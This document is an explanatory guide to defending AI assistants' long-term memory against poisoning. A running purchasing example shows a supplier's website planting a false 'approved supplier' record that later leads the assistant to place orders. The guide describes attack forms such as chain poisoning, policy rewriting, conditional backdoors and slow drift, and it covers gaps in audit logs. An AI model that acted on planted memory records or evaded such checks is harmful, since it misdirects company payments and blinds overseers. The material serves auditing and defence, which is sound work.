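Google recommends human review when an agent acts on critical systems. A person can stop an attack that every label and scanner has missed, but only if the approval covers the exact action. Louck's approval works once and is tied to the tool, the value (such as the payee) and the amount. If Ruth approves a payment of 96 euros to Carrow, the assistant can't reuse her approval to pay Velden, and changing the payee cancels it.

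Asking for approval before every action would wear people down. Suppose Company A's employees place 400 orders a day, and the supplier's name in 20 of them comes from outside text. With an origin rule, the software could ask about those 20 and let orders with confirmed values proceed. Neither Louck nor the researchers behind the stricter gate measured how carefully people read such requests after several months. Louck also doesn't know how often two trusted sources would be available.

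### The Velden record reaches a purchase order

Three weeks ago, the assistant read Velden's web page and saved "Velden is Company A's approved glove supplier" to Ruth's memory, and the write gate allowed it. Ruth now asks for "the usual gloves", and the assistant prepares an order with Velden.

| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Passes | The record is in Ruth's own scope |
| Age | Passes | It is recent and nobody has marked it invalid |
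| Signature | Passes | The platform signed it when the assistant saved it |
| Content screening | Probably passes | It is an ordinary statement with no command |
| Origin | Stops the order | A website's claim can't choose the supplier for a purchase |
| Approval | Depends on Ruth | She may not know which suppliers Company A has approved |

The age check could even help Velden. If the software treats the two supplier records as a contradiction and keeps the newer one, it will withhold "I prefer Carrow for gloves". The signature check would stop the order only if an intruder had written the newer record directly to the database.

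The origin check fails if the label is wrong. If Ruth had clicked a link that filled in the request to remember Velden, the claim would have arrived as her own message, and Louck's rule would have let it trigger an order. The stricter gate would still require a recorded confirmation for the purchase. It would also require one for Carrow, because a model inferred that preference from a single order.

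The approval request should therefore give Ruth information she can't get from memory: "Velden: no previous orders, not on Company A's supplier list. Suggested by Velden's own website." If the software has already checked the list, it can refuse the order without asking her.

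## Logging memory changes, tracing a bad record and undoing it

If the Velden record gets past every check, the first sign of trouble may be an invoice. Someone at Company A then has to find out where the record came from and which orders it affected. They can do that only if the platform or the software firm was already keeping the necessary information.

### What a log entry should hold

Microsoft wants security teams to have clear records of attempts to access memory and of what changed in it, when, why and from where. The table shows what an entry for one write could contain.

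| Field | Example | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who | User `ruth-71`, through the service account `assistant-prod` | Separates Ruth's requests from those of a maintenance program |
| What changed | Record created, with the old text (none) and the new text | Allows someone to restore the old text |
| When | Day 0, 09:42 | Limits the search to later sessions |
| Source | User message, filled in by a link on Velden's website | Finds other records from the same website |
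| Session | `s-1180` | Leads to the conversation |
| Model | Version of the extraction model and of its instructions | Finds other records that a faulty version wrote |

The first field needs to record both the user and the account that made the call. If the backend calls the memory service under one account and the log records only that account, every write appears to come from the same source. TechInformed reports that Microsoft's June 2026 playbook for investigators flags agents that people can use without logging in, because it may be hard to attribute their activity to a named person.

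Software has to set the source field, which Amazon's platform didn't allow for long-term records until June 2026. Before then, a model inferred their metadata. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports strictly consistent metadata for long-term memory* (2026) announced a setting that carries a value from the application through extraction and consolidation unchanged. If the firm uses this setting to attach the session ID and source to each logged message, the record about Velden will have them too. Only the firm's own web page can detect that a link filled in Ruth's message and add that to the metadata.

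Metadata matters even more when the firm sends data straight to extraction, because AWS doesn't store a conversation event. Without a source ID, there may be nothing to connect the record to the system it came from.

### Logging what the agent reads

A write log shows that the Velden record has existed since day 0, but not which of Ruth's later requests it affected, because the model received the record only when a search returned it. The log therefore also needs an entry for each read, with the session and the ID and version of every record that went into the model's input.

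Amazon's built-in logging is less detailed. AWS's *AgentCore generate memory observability data* lists the fields of each span, a log entry for one operation. The span for a search includes the memory store, the namespace and any errors, but no record IDs. An investigator could see that the assistant searched Ruth's preferences at 10:14, but not whether the search returned the Velden record. Spans cover only six operations, which don't include fetching a single record by its ID. The extraction logs identify the session and the event that the model processed, but their listed fields don't include the resulting record's ID.

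The customer also has to enable these spans and logs. According to AWS's *Logging data events*, CloudTrail, the general log of calls to AWS services, leaves out operations on the data inside a resource by default, and recording them costs extra. If they aren't recorded, the firm can save the records' IDs in its own backend, which receives the records before it builds the model's input.

Google's revision history also records changes but not reads, so a firm on Memory Bank needs the same code in its backend. Anthropic's design already provides much of the read log, because the session's event stream records each tool call and its result, including each time the agent opens a memory file. The stream gives a fairly exact list of what the agent read, but it doesn't show when a developer opens Ruth's file through the web console, because that happens outside any session.

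Read logs grow quickly. If 2,500 employees each make eight requests a day and every search returns three records, the log gains 60,000 lines a day. Storing IDs instead of text keeps the log small and leaves fewer copies of Ruth's personal details to delete later.

A read entry proves that the record was in the input, but not that it caused the order. To test whether it did, the firm can run the same request several times with the record and several times without it, using the same model version. If the assistant chooses Velden only when the record is there, the record probably caused the order.

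### How long each platform keeps earlier versions

Anthropic saves an immutable version of a memory each time it changes. Each version contains the memory's full text, and the platform attributes an agent's changes to its session. Anthropic keeps versions for 30 days. If the memory still exists, Anthropic keeps its recent versions regardless of their age, but it doesn't specify how many count as recent. A file with the laboratory's address, edited twice a year, would probably keep its history, but a preferences file that the assistant rewrites every day could lose its day 0 version after a month. Firms that want a longer history have to export the versions themselves.

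Anthropic's platform has no restore function, so an administrator fetches the old text and writes it back as a new change. The update can include a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) of the version the administrator last read, and the platform rejects the update if the file has changed since then. This prevents a correction from overwriting, for example, a delivery day that Ruth's assistant saved a minute earlier.

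Google keeps revisions by default for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* shows that a revision also holds the fact the model extracted, as it was before consolidation. If the store contains "Carrow needs no second quote for gloves", a reviewer can see whether the model extracted that sentence from a conversation or produced it by merging two others. In a profile, each field is a separate memory with its own history, so a reviewer can trace and correct Ruth's role without changing her other fields.

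Google's rollback function returns one memory to a chosen revision. The firm can label revisions with the ID of their data source and filter by that label, but Google lists revisions for only one memory at a time, so finding everything that one conversation changed would mean going through all of Ruth's memories. It is easier to save the response that Google sends after generating memories, which lists each affected memory and, for updates and deletions, the previous revision.

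The history has two weak points. A caller can turn revisions off for a single request, so a program with write access can change a memory without leaving a trace in the history. And once a memory is gone, including when consolidation deletes it, its revisions remain available for no more than 48 hours. If the Velden claim led the model to delete "I prefer Carrow for gloves", the firm would have two days to restore that memory, compared with a year if the model had rewritten it instead.

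Amazon doesn't offer numbered versions of memory records. Consolidation marks outdated records as INVALID but keeps them, and AWS says this makes the full sequence of changes recoverable for forensic work. AWS's guidance doesn't specify how long they are kept. Deleting a record directly permanently removes it, according to AWS's *delete_memory_record* documentation.

AWS's *Memory record streaming* describes an optional feature that notifies the customer's account whenever a record is created, changed or deleted, which lets a firm build its own history. With the full-content setting, notifications of new and changed records include the text. Deletion notices contain only IDs, so the firm can recover deleted text only if it saved the earlier notification. AWS also counts the notifications it fails to deliver, and that count should have an alarm.

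The same page lists consolidation as a cause of deletion notices, which seems to conflict with AWS's statement that consolidation doesn't delete records. Before relying on INVALID records, the firm should replace a test record and check whether it can still read the old one.

| Platform | What it keeps | For how long | How to undo a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A full version for each change | 30 days, or longer for recent versions of existing memories | Write the old text back |
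| Google | A revision for each change | 365 days by default, but 48 hours after deletion | Roll back one memory at a time |
| Amazon | Replaced records marked INVALID, and optional notifications | No stated period for INVALID records | Write a corrected record |

The conversation behind a record expires on its own schedule. On Amazon's platform, the customer chooses how long to keep it, up to 365 days, according to HKU SPACE's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory*, a repost of an AWS article. AWS's sample command for streaming sets this to 30 days, and Google's sample code for revisions also uses 30 days. If a developer copied either sample, anyone looking on day 45 for evidence from day 0 would find it gone.

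### Memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Company A's employees may also use Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams. Company A's own administrators manage Copilot's memory. Copilot stores the user's custom instructions, saved memories, and details it infers from past chats in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox.

The range of material Copilot draws on has grown. Microsoft's *(Updated) Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot* (2025) announced that Copilot would also remember highlights from people's chats and emails with each other by default. Microsoft's *MC1158329* announced that Copilot would also use chat history to personalise its responses, and that a redesigned settings page would show users more clearly what it remembers.

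Administrators control memory with the Enhanced personalization setting, which is on by default. They can turn it off for the whole tenant or for particular users, and affected users can't turn it back on. When the setting is off, Copilot stops using saved memories but keeps them, and after 30 days it deletes the details it inferred from chat history. If Company A turned the setting off on day 45, a planted memory would stop having an effect at once, but it would still be in Ruth's mailbox when the company turned the setting back on. Administrators can't restrict what kinds of information Copilot remembers, so Company A couldn't ban memories about suppliers.

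Administrators read memories through eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for finding content in legal and compliance cases. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, Microsoft, 2026) explains that each memory is stored as a contact card, so a search also returns the user's address book. The memories are in a subfolder called `CopilotMemory`, so administrators can tell them from other contacts after an export. Custom instructions don't appear in eDiscovery, and the user has to export them.

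According to a set of questions and answers from Microsoft dated May 2026, memory actions generate no audit entries. In June, Microsoft announced that Copilot records memory updates in the organisation's audit logs and that analysts can query a `MemoryUpdated` field in Defender and Sentinel, its security monitoring products. The June announcement presumably replaces the earlier answer, but Microsoft says the feature depends on configuration and licensing. An administrator can check whether Copilot is logging updates by saving a harmless memory and looking for its audit entry.

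According to Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview*, an audit record identifies the user, the conversation thread, the files Copilot opened and the model. It doesn't contain the text of prompts or answers, so the analyst still has to find the conversation and the memory in the mailbox. Microsoft's stated goal is to trace how a memory influenced later interactions, but the field it announced covers only updates to memories, not their use.

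Microsoft's statements about retention also conflict. The June announcement says memory follows the same "retention rules" as email, chat and documents. The May answers say retention policies don't apply to Copilot memory, and davidrobbins adds that legal holds, which stop people from destroying evidence during a dispute, don't preserve it either. Microsoft's product roadmap supports the May answers, since on 21 August *RM569612* (2026) still listed retention for Copilot memory as in development, with release planned for September 2026. The feature is meant to preserve old versions of memory items so that administrators can track changes.

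The dates in such notices can change. Microsoft first planned to start drawing on chats and emails in September 2025, and was still revising the timeline in February 2026. Until memory appears in Company A's own retention settings, its administrators should assume that a memory Ruth deletes is gone, even during a lawsuit.

### When the log itself has gaps

Documented log entries don't always appear. Microsoft's documentation lists the administrative actions logged in Copilot Studio, the company's tool for building custom agents. For Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), researchers created an agent, changed its settings and waited 24 hours for the log entries. None appeared for publishing the agent, sharing it, changing its login requirement or changing its conversation logging.

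On 2 September 2025, Datadog reported to Microsoft that some changes to agents were not being logged. Anyone with permission to edit an agent could have removed the login requirement, turned off conversation logging, published the agent and extracted its data anonymously, and the security team would have had no record of the changes or the conversations. Microsoft rated the gap as important and fixed it by early October. In November, two of the four affected actions, changing the login requirement and changing conversation logging, again failed to appear in the logs. They were still logged only inconsistently when Datadog published its findings in March 2026, and Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Datadog sells monitoring products, but it gives the exact event names and its procedure, so customers can repeat the test.

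In the other case, Copilot's audit records could omit a file that Copilot had used. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* recounts an August 2025 article by Zack Korman, who found a way to make this happen. After Microsoft closed the gap, the site asked Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or citing it, and the record named the file. The site's test covered one prompt on one system.

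Neither case involved memory directly, but an investigator would use the file list to find a document that planted a memory. Saved memories have no expiry date, so if Copilot saved a false supplier in July 2025 from a file that the audit record omitted, the memory could still be in use today with no trace of its source.

### From day 45 back to day 0

Suppose Velden's website has a "Summarize with AI" button, like those Microsoft (2026) found on real companies' websites. Ruth clicks it, and the link opens the purchasing assistant with a request already filled in. The assistant also keeps shared procedures for the laboratory team, which includes Ruth's colleague Priya. The table shows what happens next.

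| Day | What happens | Records read | Records written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ruth sends the request from the link, which also asks the assistant to remember Velden | None | R1: "Velden is Company A's approved glove supplier" |
| 14 | Ruth asks for the usual gloves, and the assistant orders from Velden | R1 | R2: "I order gloves from Velden" |
| 28 | Ruth orders again and mentions that deliveries now come on Thursdays | R2 | R3: a team procedure to order gloves from Velden. R4: "Deliveries come on Thursdays" |
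| 40 | Priya orders gloves | R3 | R5: "I order gloves from Velden", in Priya's scope |
| 45 | The finance department finds three invoices from a supplier that isn't on its list | | |

Automatic alarms would probably not have found the problem earlier. AWS suggests alarms for searches across namespaces, frequent writes by one agent and sudden increases in failed extractions, but R1 was a single successful write in Ruth's own namespace. According to TechInformed, the Microsoft playbook treats more than 50 Copilot events by one user in an hour as worth checking, but Ruth placed two orders in a month.

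Microsoft (2026) recommends that investigators of AI activity begin with who used the system, when, and which services were involved. They then look at what the system accessed, and consider alerts only in that context. For the purchasing assistant, the investigator traces the invoice for the day 14 order to Ruth's session, where the read log shows that R1 was in the model's input. The write entry for R1 leads to the day 0 session, which contains a message telling the assistant to remember Velden. If the firm's web page didn't record that a link supplied the text, the message looks as if Ruth typed it, and she may have to explain a message she doesn't remember writing.

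How far this works on day 45 depends on the platform and its settings.

| Platform | Text of R1 as first saved | The conversation on day 0 | Ruth's old Carrow preference, if R1 replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Available if it is still among the recent versions of an existing file | In the session's transcript, unless somebody deleted it | Available on the same condition |
| Google | Available under the default of 365 days | Not in the revision, so the firm needs its own copy | Available if the model rewrote the record, lost since day 2 if it deleted it |
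| Amazon | Available in the record, or in a saved notification | Available if the firm keeps events for longer than 45 days | Marked INVALID, if the firm can still read it |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | The memory is available in the mailbox, but without older versions until retention covers memory | Audit details for 180 days by default, and the chat itself unless a company policy has deleted it | Not available, for the same reason |

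The last row assumes that the link opened Copilot instead of the purchasing assistant. Microsoft says the 180 days depend on the organisation's licence and audit settings. A keyword search is the easiest way to find the chat, but it returns only the messages that contain the word. An option in eDiscovery adds the other messages in the conversation from 12 hours before and after each match. If the instruction came from a SharePoint file instead of a link, Microsoft can flag the injection and name the file in the audit data, provided its classifier recognised the injection.

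### Finding everything the record influenced

A search of the read log for R1 returns only the order on day 14. The assistant used R2 on day 28, and Priya's assistant never read R1 or R2. The *MemoryDojo* experiments also showed this kind of spread through newer records.

The investigator therefore has to repeat the search. Let *B*₀ be the set that contains only R1. Each round adds the records that affected sessions wrote:

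*B*ₙ₊₁ = *B*ₙ ∪ {records written in any session that had read a record in *B*ₙ}

The search ends when a round adds no records. Here the first round adds R2, the second adds R3 and R4, and the third adds R5. The sessions to review are those that read any of these records, and they include all three orders.

This method tends to include too many records. R4, the Thursday delivery day, is in the set only because Ruth mentioned it in an affected session. R4 is correct, but someone has to check it to find that out. The method can also miss records if a background job combined several sessions without logging which ones, or if a colleague copied R3 into a document by hand.

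Company A could instead search its purchasing system for Velden and find the same three orders in a minute, but the search would miss any effect of the bad record that didn't lead to an order. If another colleague had asked whether Velden was an approved supplier and the assistant had said yes, only the read log would show it.

Without a read log, the firm has to treat as suspect every session that could have retrieved one of these records. If the laboratory team's 25 people have each held 30 sessions since day 0, that is 750 sessions. The firm can reduce the number by rebuilding the store as it was on each date and repeating the searches, but this needs a complete version history and an unchanged search system.

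### Removing the record and its descendants

Deleting R1 immediately on day 45 can destroy evidence on all three agent platforms. On Google's platform, deletion starts the 48-hour limit. On Amazon's, it permanently removes the record. On Anthropic's, it ends the exception that protects the recent versions of an existing memory, and because R1 is more than 30 days old, its history could disappear. Before deleting R1, the firm should stop the assistant from using the affected stores, for example by running it without memory for the laboratory team, and export the versions, conversations and logs.

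It can then delete R1, R2 and R5, return R3 to the team's earlier procedure and keep R4. Restoring the whole store to its state before day 0 would be simpler, but the team would lose 45 days of correct updates, including the change to Thursday.

Merged records need more care because a rollback can also undo correct changes. Suppose consolidation produced "I order gloves from Velden, for delivery on Thursdays". Rolling this back to the revision before day 0 restores Carrow as the supplier, but also the old Tuesday delivery. Google's revisions show each extracted fact separately, so an administrator can write a corrected sentence by hand that keeps the new delivery day.

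A deleted record can also return. The log still contains the day 0 conversation with the text about Velden, and any process that reads old conversations, such as Anthropic's Dreams job, may extract the claim again. AWS lets developers rerun failed extractions, so a job that failed on day 0 could save the claim on day 50. The firm should exclude the affected sessions from all such jobs and correct any reorganised copy of the store that a Dreams job has made since day 0.

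### Erasing personal data while keeping a history

Investigators want a complete history of memory changes, but privacy law may require a firm to delete part of it. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, people can require an organisation to erase their personal data in certain situations, such as when it no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected them. Exceptions include data needed for legal obligations or legal claims.

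Suppose Ruth leaves Company A on day 60 and asks it to erase her data while the company is still disputing the Velden orders. The company may have grounds to keep the records about Velden but would struggle to justify keeping a note about her latex allergy, and both may be in the same file.

Anthropic offers redaction, which removes the text of an old version but keeps the entry showing who made the change and when. Anthropic recommends it for leaked secrets and for users' deletion requests. Redaction works on one version at a time, and each version is a full copy of the file, so if the allergy stayed in Ruth's preferences through 40 edits, the firm has to redact 40 versions. The firm can't redact the current version, so it first has to write a new version without the sentence or delete the memory.

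Redaction settles only part of the conflict. The remaining entry is still about Ruth if it contains her user ID or leads to it. The firm can reduce this problem by logging a random number instead of the user ID and keeping the list that links numbers to people elsewhere. After it deletes Ruth's line from that list, the log still shows that one user's session wrote R1 and placed two orders. The session transcripts also remain until the customer deletes them, and they may repeat the sentence the firm redacted. Anthropic's option for keeping no customer data covers this service only for self-hosted agents.

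Erasure is simpler on Google's platform, because old revisions become unavailable within 48 hours of the memory's deletion. Amazon's customers have to consider the current record, earlier records marked INVALID, the logged conversation and any text that streaming copied into their own storage. Deleting the conversation alone isn't enough, because records already extracted from an event stay in place, according to PolicyLayer's *memory_delete_event*, which reproduces the description of an AWS tool.

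Copilot also keeps a saved memory after the user deletes the chat that created it. If Ruth deleted the chat that the Velden link opened, the planted memory would remain until she also removed it in her settings. Microsoft does remove details that Copilot infers from chat history, within seven days of the user deleting every chat that mentioned them. A company policy that deletes chats after three months also leaves saved memories in place, so on day 100 an investigator could find the planted memory without the conversation that explains it.

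The retention feature on Microsoft's roadmap would help that investigator by preserving old versions of memories. Company A's administrators could also still access a memory after Ruth has deleted it, so they would need to include the old versions when they answer her request for erasure.

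## Testing whether the controls work

Vendor documentation describes what a control should do, but one wrong setting at the software firm can defeat the control. An auditor can find such mistakes by planting known records in the purchasing assistant and looking for them where they should never appear. The tests should run on a copy of the system with the same roles, policies and software versions, because tests on the live system would leave false records that the assistant might act on. Invented employees at two test companies can stand in for Ruth, Omar and Priya.

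### Planting a marker in one user's memory

A marker, often called a canary, is a random string that appears nowhere else, such as `kestrel-48213`. If it turns up in Ruth's session, it can only have come from the record where the auditor put it. A model that extracts or merges records may drop or reword the string, so Margalit and colleagues put each marker in the record's metadata and gave each secret its own distinctive wording. They searched for that wording to have the best chance of detecting a leak.

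For the purchasing assistant, Omar's test record could read "Carrow charges us 4.17 euros a box for nitrile gloves". Ruth's should have a different price for the same gloves, because a faulty search is most likely to mix up similar records. *Securing the Agent* (2026), which tested document search for three invented client departments, also gave them overlapping topics.

The auditor should first query the platform to see which user it associates with each login, as Margalit and colleagues did, and confirm that Omar can find his own record. If his search returns nothing, an empty result for Ruth does not show that the controls work. Where extraction runs in the background, the auditor also has to wait for it to finish. *Securing the Agent* paired 300 permitted searches with 300 forbidden ones in each set-up, so a system that returned nothing to anybody would fail.

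### Trying every route to the marker

The auditor runs each test as Omar, as his colleague, as an employee of the other company and through a second agent, such as one for travel bookings. AWS lists 15 memory operations for Amazon's platform, including the three batch operations, so the four callers give 60 combinations to test, not counting administrator accounts. Testers can easily overlook the two operations that list and restart extraction jobs, because neither fetches a memory record.

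| Route | What the auditor does | Expected result | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Asks as Ruth what Carrow charges for gloves | Only Ruth's price | The search has a missing or wrong scope |
| False user ID | Sends Ruth's token with Omar's ID or namespace | Refusal | The service trusts the request over the token |
| Single record | Fetches, then tries to delete, Omar's record by its ID | Refusal | Anyone who learns a record's ID can use it |
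| Lists | Lists users, sessions, records and extraction jobs as Ruth | Refusal, or only Ruth's own | One call reveals the IDs that other attacks need |
| Batch calls | Changes records of both users in one request, under the assistant's role | Refusal | The assistant has a maintenance program's permissions |
| Misfiled write | Logs a message from Ruth under Omar's ID | Refusal, and no new record for Omar | Ruth can plant records that later checks treat as Omar's |
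| Around the gateway | Calls the memory service directly with the backend's old role | Refusal | Callers can avoid the gateway's policies |
| Administration | Opens the record as a developer, a support worker and each service account | Only approved roles succeed, and each success appears in the log | Too many people can read memories, or nobody would know that they had |

Some platforms need extra steps. On Foundry, the false-ID test includes sending Omar's ID from a browser in the user ID header. On Anthropic's platform, the auditor searches every directory attached to Ruth's session and tries to write to the `read_only` stores. On any platform, the test users should include one whose ID begins with another's, as Alicea does with Alice, to catch access rules that match only the start of an ID.

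A test that checks only the agent's reply can miss a leak, because an agent can leave a password out of its answer and still copy it into a file. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) therefore looks for canary strings in the visible answer, the files the agent writes and the log of its tool calls. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) checks the user's own memory store, other users' stores and the transcript sent to the model that writes memories. It plants private facts in ordinary-looking files, such as a half-completed loan application called `form.txt`, and counts how often the agent opens them, to distinguish an agent that protected the information from one that never saw it.

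*Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) reports that no prompt extracted another tenant's data. That test covered only what users could type, and the design has separate leakage rates for database credentials and shared logs. An auditor who searched the purchasing assistant's logs for `kestrel-48213` might find a copy even if the assistant would never reveal it in conversation.

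### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the auditor sends 300 requests by one route and none returns Omar's marker. If each request independently had probability *p* of leaking, the chance of a clean run would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% when *p* = 1% and lower when *p* is higher. The auditor can therefore put the true leak rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. After *n* clean requests, the 95% upper limit on the leak rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

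| Clean trials | The true leak rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An upper limit of 1% on the leak rate still allows 200 leaks a day if 2,500 employees each make eight requests a day. Ruling out a rate of one leak a day would take about 60,000 trials with no leaks.

The calculation also covers only the routes that were tested. The 80 clean searches of the MemClaw memory service put the leak rate on that route below 3.7%, but a different search test of the same service returned forbidden secrets 44% of the time. More trials on the first route would have lowered that limit without finding the fault.

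Repeating one request 300 times doesn't give 300 independent trials. If a fixed rule refuses Ruth's token once, it will probably refuse it every time, so a few attempts on each of the 60 combinations are more useful than hundreds on one. Many attempts are useful where the outcome varies, as it does with the wording of a search. They are also useful for finding timing faults, such as a backend that confuses two users who press Enter in the same second. To test for that, a script should send pairs of requests from Ruth and Omar simultaneously.

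A system fails the test if it has even one confirmed leak between companies, however low its average leak rate. The average can also make leaks look rarer, depending on which calls it counts. *Securing the Agent* defines one rate as the share of forbidden searches that return somebody else's data, and another as the share of all calls that do. If 30 of its 300 forbidden searches leaked and nothing else did, the first rate would be 10%. The second would be 4.3%, because it also counts the 300 permitted searches and 90 prompt-injection attempts, assuming one call each.

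### Running access rules in log-only mode

Amazon's policy engine can run in `LOG_ONLY` mode, where it logs its decision on each request but blocks nothing, or in `ENFORCE` mode, where it acts on the decision. The firm should begin in `LOG_ONLY` mode and compare the logged decisions with a list of expected decisions written beforehand.

| Request | Expected decision | Likely cause of a different one |
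|---|---|---|
| Ruth lists her own logged events | Allow | Her user ID in the store differs from the one in her token |
| Ruth lists Omar's events | Deny | A broader rule also permits the request |
| Ruth searches her own records | Allow | The rule tests a field that searches don't have |
| Ruth searches without giving a namespace | Deny | A rule permits searches with no condition |
| A caller whose token has no user ID lists events | Deny | A rule accepts any valid token |

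The third row tests for the missing-field problem. AWS checks a new policy against the fields of the operations it covers, but not against every request that might reach it later. A policy can therefore become `ACTIVE` and still refuse legitimate requests with a 403 error. For searches, the auditor should try both `namespace` and `namespacePath`, because a rule that tests only one will fail if the software sends the other.

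AWS recommends checking that a field is present before reading it. In a rule that grants access, a missing field then leads to a predictable refusal. But if a rule forbids access only when an actor ID is present and equals Omar's, it doesn't apply to a request without an actor ID, and another rule may allow that request. The auditor should remove each field in turn and check whether the request is allowed.

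Ordinary traffic shows which legitimate requests a policy would break, but it contains few requests from Ruth for Omar's data, so the auditor has to send those. After switching to `ENFORCE`, the firm should rerun all the isolation tests. If somebody forgets to switch, the log will show correct refusals while the gateway still forwards every request.

### Following an effect across sessions

An auditor who plants text about Velden, sees Ruth's next order go to Carrow and ends the test may have stopped too early. Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina studied this problem with their 2,614 simulated attacks. The colleague explains in Stuff that they examined how an agent's behaviour changed over time, as well as whether the attack succeeded. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026) reports that the study appeared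 in *IEEE Access*.

The four attack types were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. In the purchasing assistant, chain poisoning might be one false record that leads the assistant to write another, and policy rewriting might be a note that Company A no longer requires second quotes. A backdoor might activate only when an order exceeds 1,000 euros. Backdoors and slow drift were the two types that step-by-step checks could miss. Some agents looked less suspicious at one stage than at the one before, even though the attack later worked.

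Neither account gives detection rates, so the study supports longer tests, but an auditor can't use it to estimate how many attacks a short test would miss. iXBT notes that the simulated attacks can't show how common such attacks are in practice.

A checker that compares each new value only with the previous one can miss slow drift. Suppose it accepts any change of up to 10%, and an attacker starts with a remembered threshold of 500 euros for requiring a second quote and raises it by 10% ten times. Every change passes, and the threshold ends at about 1,297 euros. A checker that applied the same limit to the difference from Company A's original rule would have stopped the second change, to 605 euros.

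Microsoft advises red teams, which attack a system to test it, to cover poisoning over several turns, delayed tool use, leaks between contexts and instructions assembled across sessions. The following tests could cover three of these.

| Test | Steps | Expected result | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant instruction | A web page asks for Velden on orders above 1,000 euros. The auditor places 20 small orders, then one for 1,200 euros | Every order uses a supplier that Company A approved | Origin checks don't cover records that wait for a condition |
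| Assembled claim | Three sessions each store one harmless-looking note about Velden. A fourth orders gloves | The same | The software judges records only one at a time |
| Slow drift | Each of ten sessions suggests a slightly higher threshold | Every order above 500 euros gets a second quote | Memory can override a company rule |

To show that memory caused a failure, the auditor needs a matching run without memory. *Remembering More, Risking More* counts a violation only if a model judges the run with memory unsafe, the same request without memory is safe, and the unsafe content matches something the agent retrieved. The auditor can then look for the record responsible by removing retrieved records one at a time and rerunning the request. This can miss the cause if two records both name Velden, because removing either one leaves the other in place, so the auditor should also remove them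 together. *DriftGuard* (2026) aims to estimate each retrieved record's contribution while the agent is running, instead of only flagging suspicious text.

The probes should stay the same while the memory grows. *Remembering More, Risking More* used fixed probes on eight memory designs and found that the same agent's safety changed substantially as memory accumulated. Each probe should run on a copy of the store, since the assistant might otherwise save the test order and learn from it.

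How long the test should last depends on the memory software. When Yang and colleagues mixed tasks from several areas, in four of their five systems the planted text affected fewer tasks more than 30 sessions after it arrived than in the first ten. In the fifth, Letta, it affected about 15% of tasks throughout. Letta's core memory supplies the same context to every session, so a record that gets into it can stay in use. Tests of designs like this should run well past 30 sessions.

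### Four rates to keep apart

"The attack succeeded in 60% of cases" can mean several things, so the auditor should report each of these separately.

| Measure | What it counts | Controls it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Planted texts that reach the store, word for word or reworded | The write gate |
| Retrieval | Later requests in which planted text enters the model's input | Scope, age and screening checks |
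| Action | Later requests in which the assistant does what the text wanted | Origin limits and approvals |
| Cost | Ordinary tasks lost and harmless records refused | All of them |

The rates differ in the tests by Yang and colleagues. The table covers the stages after storage, for the planted text before the researchers adapted it to each system.

| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved the text | Tasks affected, among those that retrieved it | Tasks affected, among all later tasks |
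|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% | 23% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 33% | 23% | 8% |
| Letta | 65% | 24% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 57% | 14% | 8% |
| Memora | 86% | 24% | 20% |

Graphiti did better than A-MEM because it retrieved the text less often. Once the text was retrieved, the agent was equally likely to act on it with either system. Letta had about twice Graphiti's share of affected tasks, but at least one later task went wrong in 17% of Letta's runs, compared with 25% of Graphiti's. For an assistant that handles payments, the percentage of runs matters more.

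The meaning of "attack success rate" also varies. Dash and colleagues use it for how often planted content reaches memory, while Yang and colleagues use it for how often an agent acts on the planted text in the session where it first reads it. A vendor that quotes a low attack success rate should say which one it measured. Torres and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by reporting storing and acting separately.

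Cost needs its own set of harmless cases. Dash and colleagues ran four prompt-injection defences on their poisoning attacks and on 2,997 harmless examples.

| Defence | Attacks detected | Harmless examples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 68% | 1% |
| CommandSans | 52% | 45% |
| PIGuard | 38% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 23% | 53% |

DataFilter flagged harmless text more than twice as often as attacks. PromptArmor did best, catching 84% of attacks with recognisable commands but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past experience. Adapting PromptArmor to memory poisoning lowered its detection rate to 62%. Retraining PIGuard raised its detection rate to 48% and its false alarm rate to 5%.

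An attack can damage an assistant's memory without noticeably reducing the number of tasks it completes. When Yang and colleagues began runs with a long conversation history, poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as before, but three of the five systems became worse at answering questions about the earlier conversations. The auditor should therefore also ask the assistant about Ruth's genuine preferences after each attack.

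Microsoft suggests tracking the percentage of memory operations that the firm logs with full provenance. The auditor can measure this by performing 100 known operations and counting the complete log entries. Microsoft also suggests tracking the share of threat scenarios that detection rules cover, but a rule can exist and never fire, so the auditor should try to trigger each one. In a recovery drill, the auditor can plant a record and time how long the firm takes to find and remove it.

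### How closely the benchmarks resemble a company's system

Several 2026 benchmarks supply ready-made attacks, though each leaves out part of what a company runs. MemoryDojo (Yang et al.) comes closest to months of office work because of its long series of tasks. But it has no employees with different access rights, doesn't cover the vendors' hosted services, and leaves defences to future work.

Dash and colleagues test more attacks, but on only one model, and they exclude memory shared by several users. *MemPoison* is more useful for comparing defences because it tests each one on the same cases. *AgentCanary* (2026) runs agents in real executable environments and includes tasks in which the harmful memory is already stored. It found that most models were vulnerable and that many agents appeared to trust whatever they retrieved. Because those tasks begin after the write, they can't show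 whether a company's write gate would have refused the record.

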